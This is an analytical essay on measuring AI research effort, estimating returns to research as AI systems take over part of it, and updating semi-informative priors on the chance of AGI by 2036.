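The number of papers tracks the number of researchers only if each researcher keeps publishing at about the same rate. AI writing tools have changed that rate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that language model use was associated with a 24% to 89% increase in output per researcher, depending on the field and the author's background.

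If half of a field's researchers adopted such tools over three years and each then published 50% more, the number of papers would rise by 25% without anyone joining the field. That is almost 8% a year, nearly as much as the average growth in the AI Index series.

The effect may be smaller in AI research, since Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in the social sciences and humanities and among people who are not native English speakers. In the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't. Some of that difference probably comes from who chose to use AI, because productive researchers with large teams may have adopted it first.

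Paper counts also miss a growing share of the work, because leading companies publish less about their best systems. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 92% of notable AI models in 2025, but only 11% of AI papers in 2024. They wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the 100 most-cited of 2024. The missing work makes paper counts understate the growth of the workforce, and there is no reason to expect that error to cancel the overstatement caused by writing tools.

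### Staff at the leading companies

Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown much faster than any count of papers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. They also cite Whitfill and Wu, who found similar growth at Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024.

The rate varies between companies and sources. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post, puts growth at 2-fold a year for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's data, it gets 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. If those rates continued, the two companies would together have about 21,000 employees in 2027, nearly as many people as published at the leading conferences in 2018.

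Most of these employees may not be researchers. Epoch AI found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both companies. Its database, *AI Companies*, includes support staff at OpenAI but covers only the main AI division at Google, so it may leave out similar jobs there. If a company's sales staff grows faster than its research staff, the growth in its total headcount overstates the growth in research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers.

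Author lists are another way to count researchers at companies that still publish. The Hoover Institution found 223 people credited on five papers that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024 and 2025. Such lists exclude sales staff, but they also miss researchers whose work the company keeps secret.

The whole field can grow more slowly than these companies. Suppose they employ 5% of a field of 100,000 researchers and grow 2.5-fold a year, while the rest of the field grows by 9% a year. After two years the field has about 144,000 researchers, so it has grown by about 20% a year. But if the companies hire mainly from universities and other AI companies, much of their growth moves researchers between employers without adding to the total.

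This matters most for the narrow definition of an AI researcher, which counts only staff at companies explicitly trying to build AGI. If these companies' research teams grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, cumulative effort doubles about every nine months. Doubling takes years when the count includes all AI researchers.

### A series that starts with ten researchers

The simplest reconstruction assumes steady growth from Davidson's ten researchers in 1956 to Element AI's 22,400 in 2018. The figure of ten is rough. It matches the size of the summer study that the Dartmouth organisers proposed, but that study was to last two months, in which ten people would do less than two researcher-years of work.

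The number of researchers rose 2,240-fold in 62 years. The continuous growth rate is therefore

ln(2,240)/62 = 0.124

or 13.2% a year. Adding up the workforce over the whole period gives

(22,400 − 10)/0.124 ≈ 180,000 researcher-years

Half of this work took place in the last 5.6 years, the time the total takes to double at this rate. All the work before 1980 comes to about 1,600 researcher-years in this series, less than a month's work at 2018 staffing, so an error in the number of researchers in the 1960s has little direct effect on the total.

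Davidson assumes that the field was already growing at its later rate before 1956. On that assumption, the earlier work comes to 80 researcher-years, or eight years at 1956 staffing, and cumulative effort doubled 11.1 times between 1956 and 2018.

### Which choices change the number of doublings

The table changes one assumption at a time. Each row that counts only AI researchers assumes that the work done before 1956 equalled eight years of work at 1956 staffing.

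| Assumption | Researcher-years by 2018 | Doublings, 1956–2018 | Doublings, 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth from 10 to 22,400 | 180,000 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 researchers in 1956 | 149,000 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 researchers in 1956 | 256,000 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| No growth during two AI winters | 149,000 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| Growth of only 7% a year after 1998 | 280,000 | 11.8 | 1.2 |
| 200,000 researchers in 2018, but still 10 in 1956 | 1.25 million | 13.9 | 2.3 |
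| 200,000 researchers in 2018 and 90 in 1956 | 1.6 million | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| Hardware and software engineers included | 3.1 million | 6.1 | 1.0 |

AI winters are periods when funding and interest fell sharply, mainly in the mid-1970s and around 1990. The winter row assumes that the workforce stayed the same size from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. To reach 22,400 by 2018, it must have grown by almost 17% a year in the other years. Including the winters makes little difference to the total number of doublings, but it raises the estimate of recent growth.

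Mixing definitions can inflate the number of doublings, as the two rows with 200,000 researchers show. Tencent's count is about nine times as large as Element AI's. Using it for the present but keeping ten researchers for 1956 adds about three doublings that may never have happened. If the wider definition would also have included nine times as many people in 1956, the number of doublings would hardly change.

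The last row uses invented but plausible numbers. It adds hardware and software engineers, assuming that there were 200,000 in 2018 and that their number had grown by 7% a year, about the rate Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chip research. Many such engineers were already working in 1956, so the combined total doubled only about six times.

Changing the figure for 1956 from two to 100 removes about five doublings from the whole history but less than one from the last decade. The early doublings represent very little work, and they affect a forecast only by counting as failures, which lowers the chance of success per doubling. Recent growth matters more because it determines how many more doublings will happen in the next few years.

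Like ability, the share of their time that authors spend on research affects the number of doublings only if its average has changed.

### Two series to 2026

The steady-growth series has the workforce growing by 13.2% a year between 1998 and 2018, but the number of published papers grew by about 7% a year. Unless the number of papers per researcher fell sharply, the workforce must have been larger in 1998 than steady growth implies and grown more slowly afterwards.

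The low-growth series therefore starts with ten researchers in 1956, reaches 5,600 in 1998, and follows the growth in papers from there to 22,400 in 2018. After 2018 its assumed growth is 6% a year, close to the latest growth rate for papers. The high-growth series grows by a steady 13.2% a year until 2018 and by 19% a year afterwards, the rate at which the number of conference authors grew between 2017 and 2018. Rapid hiring at the leading companies could also produce a rate that high, if many of the recruits were new to AI research.

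| Year | Low growth: researchers | Low growth: researcher-years so far | High growth: researchers | High growth: researcher-years so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| 1998 | 5,600 | 37,000 | 1,900 | 15,000 |
| 2018 | 22,400 | 280,000 | 22,400 | 180,000 |
| 2026 | 36,000 | 510,000 | 90,000 | 570,000 |

By 2026 the high-growth series has two and a half times as many researchers as the low-growth series, but the cumulative totals differ by only about 12%. The low-growth series has more work from before 2018, which nearly makes up for its smaller workforce since then. Both series have doubled between 12 and 13 times since 1956.

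The low-growth and high-growth series differ much more in their recent pace. Since 2018, cumulative effort has doubled 0.9 times in the low-growth series and 1.7 times in the high-growth one. If each workforce kept growing at its current rate, the ten years to 2036 would add 1.0 doubling in the low-growth series and 2.4 in the high-growth one.

The true figure could lie outside this range. The OECD's figure for the decade to 2019, 3% growth a year, is lower than the rate in the low-growth series, and a count limited to the leading companies would grow far faster than the high-growth series. Both series also include only people, so the work that AI systems now do would have to be added separately.

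## Returns to effort in AI research, now that AI does part of it

Counting researchers shows how much effort has gone into AI, but not how much progress that effort has produced. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research effort.

### The return to research in AI

The ratio equals the return only while algorithms improve by a steady percentage each year, because rising effort then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. The ratio becomes unreliable if AI progress suddenly speeds up.

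Research effort here includes computing power as well as people, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They reason that a company trying to keep costs down will move money between staff and chips until another dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research effort. Buying 1% more of an input that takes up a third of the budget then adds about a third of a percent to research effort.

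Each year, staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at a third of the cost of developing a model. If experiments account for the other two-thirds, research effort grows 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year. They also use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so the return to research is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

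Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply returns of 0.4 to 2.1.

AI assistants add to the uncertainty, because the companies don't publish what they spend on running them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose assistants averaged 5% of research spending in a year when their use grew 100-fold and everything else tripled. Total effort would have grown 3.6-fold, and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency would mean a return of 0.86.

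### What a return of 1 means for the unit

A return of 1 lies between the 0.29 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the US economy and the 5 or so they imply for chips. If the return is 1, φ equals 1 − λ, so φ is 0.25 when λ is 0.75 and 0.8 when λ is 0.2. For any λ above zero, φ is below 1, which favours counting percentage increases in effort rather than researcher-years.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's 2024 survey of methods and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied how past progress in algorithms affects further progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both also estimated that φ is too low for progress to speed up without more effort or help from AI. The data in both studies come mostly from a time when people did nearly all the research.

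As with the record for the US economy, none of this shows what λ is, because staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency have all grown steadily together.

The AI data are relevant to Davidson's premise that equal percentage gains in technology have equal chances of producing AGI. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one number. It has risen by about seven points with each tripling of the computing used in training, over many orders of magnitude. If better algorithms work like more computing, each tripling of algorithmic efficiency also adds about seven points. Davidson's premise then follows if each point is equally likely to be the one that reaches AGI, but points on an index of test scores may not be equal steps towards AGI.

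### When AI progress would sustain itself

If better AI systems speed up research, progress could accelerate even with no more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this effect would have to be. On their figures, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. With a return of 1, that extra effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough to add another point and so raise effort again.

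The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Staff at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude had no effect on productivity when 3.7 Sonnet came out, a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

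Even 9% is probably too high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence. It criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Staff productivity is also only one part of research effort. If staff make up a third of the effort and computing the rest, quadrupling what staff get done raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point.

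But the threshold depends heavily on the return to research. The table assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training stage, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main training stage, frontier models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main training stage, 2024 estimate | 1.0 | 15% |
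| 3.5-fold | Whole process, 2025 estimate | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | Whole process, 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 9% a point would already be enough. The effect of each point is also probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold in every row but the first. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they don't rule out that it will soon.

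An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose training needs two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times as efficient would cut the total cost by only about half. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at the harder-to-check work that AGI also requires.

### What a researcher-year means when AI does the work

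In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI. Its first estimate was that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role on Epoch AI's proposed scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude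 was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Small grading errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, though a model that graded its own family generously could inflate both figures. Converting the 26% into effort is harder. If Claude took over 26% of staff's work completely and they spent the time saved on the rest, they would get 1.35 times as much done, by Amdahl's formula. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower because supervision takes time and staff may give Claude tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

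Counting output doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting copies and adjusting for ability. In their model, one more ECI point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old system. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would therefore be worth having 11 to 120 times as many copies. The range is wide because the value of a point in copies is very uncertain. The estimate comes from dividing the results of two separate studies of older systems.

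The same model implies that AI progress can't sustain its own acceleration until companies spend most of their research money on AI labour. If one point is worth 35% more copies and the return to research is 1, AI labour must make up about half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. If one point is worth only 16% more copies, spending the whole research budget on AI labour would still fall just short of the threshold.

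For a forecaster who counts doublings, uncertainty about how much human research AI labour is equivalent to may matter less than it seems, because AI labour is growing so fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that it is growing more than 500 times as fast as human labour. Suppose the growth is much slower, with AI doing the equivalent of 1% of the field's human research in 2026 and ten times more each year. In the low-growth series from the previous section, which has 36,000 researchers and 510,000 researcher-years so far, human work alone would add 0.3 of a doubling by the end of 2029. With AI labour, cumulative effort would double. Most of the increase would come in 2029, when AI would do 360,000 researcher-years of work. If AI did only 0.1% in 2026, it would reach that amount a year later.

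This calculation counts AI labour as ordinary staff, with λ at 1. If extra labour brings sharply diminishing returns, a surge in AI labour would speed up progress much less than the doublings suggest.

### Progress at Anthropic since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring directly what AI labour adds. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They were free to publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

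METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At the earlier pace, the progress Anthropic made in one calendar year would have taken about two.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, either because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests.

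These figures allow a very rough estimate of λ. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it made progress 1.7 times as fast. If it also made staff four times as productive, and that is equivalent to having four times as many staff, λ is 0.4. If it only doubled their productivity, λ is 0.8. Using the lower estimate of 1.4 for the overall acceleration reduces these values to 0.2 and 0.4.

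All four values are probably too low for research on algorithms. Capability also depends on training compute, which assistants don't directly increase, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than overall progress did. None of the estimates suggests that the extra labour was useless, as a λ of 0 would imply. But they cover only well-specified tasks at a single company, and they rely on staff's own impressions of their productivity.

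### Whether labour can replace experiments

Researchers need to test their ideas, and in AI this takes chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for training the final versions of its models, and the rest for experiments and other development work. If AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips for experiments, chips could limit what the new labour achieves.

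How much extra labour speeds up research depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. A clever researcher might get the same information from a smaller experiment, or spot a mistake before wasting a week of computing on it. Suppose a company has spent a third of its research budget on labour and two-thirds on experiments, and its labour then grows while its experiments don't.

| Relationship between labour and experiments | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
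|---|---|---|
| Each fully replaces the other | 4 times | 334 times |
| Each partly replaces the other, with constant spending shares | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Needed in fixed proportions | No change | No change |

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which of these is closest to the truth by looking at how AI companies responded to changes in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay. If a company spends a larger share of its money on computing when computing gets cheaper, it is probably using computing in place of researchers. If the share falls, the company probably needs the two together. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

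It is also unclear whether larger models need larger experiments. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers will need more computing power per experiment as models grow. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

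Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give computing an even larger role. They study METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. In their model, investment in computing drives algorithmic progress, so halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They offer some experimental support, which they call limited. The historical record can't confirm the model, because computing and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, a pattern that fits many other explanations.

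Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that past algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones. A company with a thousand times as much AI labour might therefore discover algorithms that it can't benefit from until it has more chips. But researchers may have found so many improvements for large models only because their employers kept building larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for a different kind of improvement.

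### More copies or faster thinking

AI labour can grow because a company runs more copies of a system or because each copy works faster, and these have different effects in the growth equation. If researchers think ten times as fast and their experiments keep up, they do ten years of work in one, so progress is ten times as fast whatever λ is. Having ten times as many researchers makes progress only 10^λ times as fast.

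| How AI labour grows 100-fold | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many copies | 2.5 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 10 times as many copies, each 10 times as fast | 16 times | 32 times | 56 times |
| The same number of copies, each 100 times as fast | 100 times | 100 times | 100 times |

A λ estimated from human researchers may not apply to copies of an AI system either. New copies don't need months of training, and a copy can pass on everything it has learned more easily than a person can. But copies may repeat each other's ideas more than different people do.

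Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines fourfold productivity in terms of speed. AI provides a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if Anthropic would be equally happy with its technical staff having no AI but working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. An assistant that writes code ten times as fast doesn't meet this standard if engineers spend most of their day deciding what to build. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's systems provided a fourfold acceleration.

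In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a thought experiment called "slow corporations" to try to estimate how much the speed and number of researchers matter. They imagined an AI company with fewer and much slower researchers but the same total computing for experiments. Most people would expect such a company to make far less progress. If so, they argue, a company with many more and much faster researchers should make far more.

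The conclusion doesn't follow if companies already employ roughly as many people as their chips can support. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally and are hard to substitute for each other. In one standard formula, cutting labour to a tenth then slows research by a factor of 5.5, while multiplying it by ten speeds research up by a factor of only 1.8. The thought experiment is still useful against the view that labour hardly matters, because anyone who holds that view has to explain why the slow company would do nearly as well, or why the benefits of labour run out just above the amount companies happen to have today.

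Fast AI researchers also change how much research can happen in a calendar year. If time matters in research mainly because each idea builds on the one before, researchers who think faster will fit many more steps into a year. If time matters because training runs and other experiments take months, faster thinking will make much less difference.

### A six-week delay that costs two or three days

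Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities in the model by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this figure is slightly too low.

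The delay sets the company back so little in the model because research continues. Staff and AI assistants go on testing ideas, so the training run can use better algorithms when it starts. The company mainly loses the new AI model's help with research during those six weeks. If that AI model would have made research 6% faster than the existing one, the company loses about two and a half days of work by going without it for 42 days.

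Waiting before using each new model delays progress more. Amodei has suggested that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps with their research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland projects that applying the longer wait to every improvement would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, by three and a half to five months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because each model arrives later and so starts helping with the next one later. They remain modest because researchers meanwhile use the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse.

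These results assume that most useful research can go ahead without the new model. If researchers instead had to see how it performed before choosing their next experiments, a six-week delay in training it would set research back by nearly six weeks. Anthropic's delay is unlikely to show which assumption is right, since even for a whole year's acceleration, METR could only narrow its estimate to between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old pace.

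## The probability of AGI under each unit

In 2021 Davidson put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 4% if each calendar year counts as a trial, and 8% if each fixed percentage increase in research effort does. Six of the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 have passed without AGI, and AI systems now do some of the research, so both figures need updating.

### Counting calendar years

After n failures, with one virtual success, the next trial fails with probability (γ − 1 + n)/(γ + n). Multiplying these probabilities over several future trials cancels nearly every term, so the chance of at least one success is

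P = 1 − (γ − 1 + n)/(γ − 1 + n + m)

where γ is again 1 divided by the first-trial probability, n is the number of past trials and m is the number of future ones. This simplifies to m/(γ − 1 + n + m). With γ at 300, 64 past years and 16 future ones, it gives 16/379, which is Davidson's 4.2%.

At the end of 2026 there are 70 past years, and ten remain until the end of 2036. The chance is then 10/379, or 2.6%. The denominator is the same as before because six trials have moved from the future to the past. Nearly all of the fall comes from having less time left, because the chance over the next sixteen years would still be 4.2%.

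### Matching log effort to calendar years

Log effort needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson derived it from the calendar-year probability rather than looking for data on how many researcher-years earlier goals took. He made the two units agree for a field growing at the typical 4.3% a year.

The simplest way to apply this is to count each 4.3% rise in cumulative effort as one trial. A typical field completes one such trial a year, so γ can stay at 300. A doubling of cumulative effort counts as 16.5 trials.

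A field growing at 11% a year completes about 2.5 trials a year. By 2020, 159 trials had failed, and another 40 would follow by 2036, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. For the ten years from the end of 2026, 174 past trials and 25 future ones give 5%. The forecast is less than two and a half times the calendar-year forecast because faster growth also means more past failures.

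The typical growth rate is a judgement. According to a note in the Open Philanthropy study, 4.3% is the growth rate of American research as a whole, which a few large, slow-growing fields may dominate. If smaller fields usually grow faster, AI's growth is less unusual. With a typical rate of 8.6%, Davidson's forecast falls from 8% to 5.1%, and the updated one from 5% to 3.2%.

The growth rate of the AI workforce is also uncertain. With the typical rate back at 4.3%, the low-growth series gives a 3% probability of AGI in the next ten years, and the high-growth series gives 7%.

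### If effort doubles every year

Now suppose that research effort doubles every year until 2036, after growing 11% a year for a long time. Staffing would grow about 1,000-fold, from 36,000 researchers to the equivalent of 37 million, so nearly all of them would have to be AI systems.

If λ is 1, cumulative effort rises 155-fold over the ten years. That is 7.3 doublings, or 120 trials, and the chance of AGI is 120/(299 + 174 + 120), or 20%.

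If λ is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in researchers only quadruples the speed of progress. Effective effort rises by 45%, compared with 9% over ten years in a typical field. That rise counts as 44 trials, which gives about a 9% chance of AGI.

| λ | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 106 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 82 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 9% |
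| Just above 0 | 25 | 5% |

Under steady growth, λ cancels out of the matching, so the estimate counts AI's faster growth in full, however little that growth achieves. This is why the last row looks wrong, since a forecaster who thinks extra researchers add almost nothing should get a probability close to the calendar-year 2.6%.

This assumes that effective effort was already growing steadily before 1956, which becomes absurd when λ is very low. At a λ of 0.05, it implies that the field started with the equivalent of 192 years of work at its 1956 size already done. For a λ that low, it is better to count elapsed time.

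### Raw effort and its prior

To count raw effort, we need a prior over researcher-years, which we can reasonably choose in two ways. For both versions here, we assume one virtual success and a field that starts with ten people in 1956 and grows at 11% a year.

One way to set the prior over researcher-years is to give AI a 25% chance of success in its first century, as the calendar-year count does. That century contains 3.3 million researcher-years, so the prior gives even odds of success within about 9.8 million. The field has done 142,000 so far and would do another 262,000 by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those ten years is then 2.6%, the same as under the calendar-year count. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2056 and growth continues, the chance for the following ten years rises to almost a third.

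The other way is to copy Davidson's matching and give the 25% chance to a ten-person field that grows at the typical 4.3% a year. Such a field accumulates about 16,000 researcher-years in a century, so the prior gives a 50% chance of success within 47,000 researcher-years. AI passed that total long ago, and this method gives a 58% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

The two methods thus disagree more than twentyfold, whereas for log effort at 11% growth they give 2.6% and 5%. Raw effort is a poor unit for a forecaster who doesn't know to within a factor of a hundred how many researcher-years AGI needs, because the choice of prior then determines nearly all of the forecast.

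### Combining the units

A forecaster who is unsure which unit is right can take a weighted average of the forecasts made under each one. As evidence comes in, the forecaster should adjust the weights in proportion to how probable that evidence was under each unit.

Suppose someone in 1956 put equal weight on calendar years and on log effort at 11% growth. Counting calendar years, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 was 299/369, or 81%. Counting log effort, it was 299/473, or 63%. Calendar years predicted the failure better, so their weight rises to

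81/(81 + 63) = 56%

and the weight on log effort falls to 44%. The combined forecast for the next ten years is 0.56 × 2.6% + 0.44 × 5.0%, or 3.7%. Without the revision it would have been 3.8%. Seventy years of failure hardly help us choose between these two units.

The absence of AGI so far is stronger evidence against raw effort with the matched prior, which gave only a 25% chance of getting this far without AGI. If this version starts with a third of the weight, it ends with 15%. But its 58% forecast is so high that it still supplies nearly three-quarters of the combined forecast of 12%. The other version of raw effort gave a 99% chance of failure, so it gains weight. It does so only because its prior made early success almost impossible, which is no evidence that a researcher-year today achieves as much as one in 1956.

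Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, then found that leaving them fixed leads to contradictions. Suppose that, on one theory, a button has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press and, on another, it never makes one. Someone who gives the theories equal weight must think the chance of ever hearing a sound is at most 50%. But if the weights never change, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of hearing one within three presses is 58%.

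The same revision can produce odd results when one of the theories is that AGI is impossible. An author's reply to comments on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* starts with a 20% chance for that theory and otherwise uses Laplace's rule, which leads to a forecast for 2036 of under 2%. Replacing Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 with 1/100 raises the forecast to 6.3%, because the failures are then less surprising.

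Davidson's combined forecast put 30% of the initial weight on each of calendar years, log effort and computing power, and 10% on AGI being impossible. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure fell to 1% with less favourable inputs and rose to 18% with more favourable ones. Davidson also calculated in advance that it would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

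### Whether the unit matters most

The table shows the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036, with one virtual success throughout.

| First-trial probability (per year) | Start date | Calendar years | Log effort, 11% growth | Effort doubling yearly, λ = 1 | Effort doubling yearly, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1956 | 5.6% | 8.3% | 31% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 2000 | 7.4% | 13% | 42% | 21% |
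| 1/300 | 1956 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 2000 | 3.0% | 6.4% | 25% | 11% |
| 1/1000 | 1956 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 9% | 3.6% |
| 1/1000 | 2000 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 10% | 4.0% |

While growth is steady, the first-trial probability matters most. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the calendar-year forecast by six, while switching from calendar years to log effort only about doubles it. In a boom, the choice of unit matters more. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is 2.6% if we count years and 20% if we count doublings with λ at 1, nearly eight times as high. Varying the first-trial probability across its whole range changes the boom forecast by just over threefold.

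The start date matters least, unless it is extremely early. People have always tried to automate their work, so one could start the count in 5000 BC. If every year since then counted as an equal trial, Davidson's calendar-year forecast for 2036 would be only 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, and weighting each year by its technological progress reduces the period before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 modern years. The forecast for the next ten years is then 1.9%, compared with 2.6% for a 1956 start.

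The number of virtual successes matters more for log effort than for calendar years, because a fast-growing field has more failures to learn from. Halving it to 0.5 lowers Davidson's high estimate for log effort from 15% to 9%.

There is also some reason to think 1/300 is too low. Knowing that AGI hadn't arrived may have influenced the range in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, as its author concedes in another reply on the forum. If so, the calculation counts the same failures twice, once in the first-trial probability and again in n.

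### Is it still clear that AGI hasn't arrived?

Every forecast here assumes that all trials up to the end of 2026 failed. That still seems right under the strict definition used so far, because Claude did none of Anthropic's research fully autonomously in the summer of 2026.

Under a looser definition, such as doing most desk work about as well as an ordinary employee, people could reasonably disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide expected quibbles over whether an outcome is AGI or only "some degree of AGI-ness", but mainly objected that there was never a clear-cut first trial either.

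Uncertainty about what qualifies as AGI has little effect on the count of failures. If we treat the last three years as disputed and leave them out, the chance of success in the next calendar year changes from 1/370 to 1/367. The larger problem is that the framework records only success or failure, so a near miss counts the same as any other failure.

Suppose we decided that AI had met the looser definition in 2026, and that in 1956 we had given equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 for that goal. Success in the seventieth year is four times as likely under 1/100, so the weight on 1/100 would rise to 80%. Anyone who thought the stricter goal was about as hard should then use a higher first-trial probability for it too. Yet the standard calculation for the stricter goal would count 2026 as one more failure and lower the forecast slightly.

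### Forecasting without looking at the systems

Davidson says the framework isn't worth using when there is good enough direct evidence. For example, nobody needs a prior for the next iPhone's release date once Apple has announced it. Similarly, someone predicting when chips will reach a certain density can extrapolate the trend, because both the current density and the target are known.

AI is in between, because researchers can measure current systems but have not agreed on a target. The evidence has also changed direction since 2021, when Davidson thought the state of AI should lower the forecast for the next few years. He listed running a company, writing a novel and doing scientific research among the tasks where AI was not close to matching people. AI systems have since solved dozens of well-known mathematical problems and taken over part of AI research.

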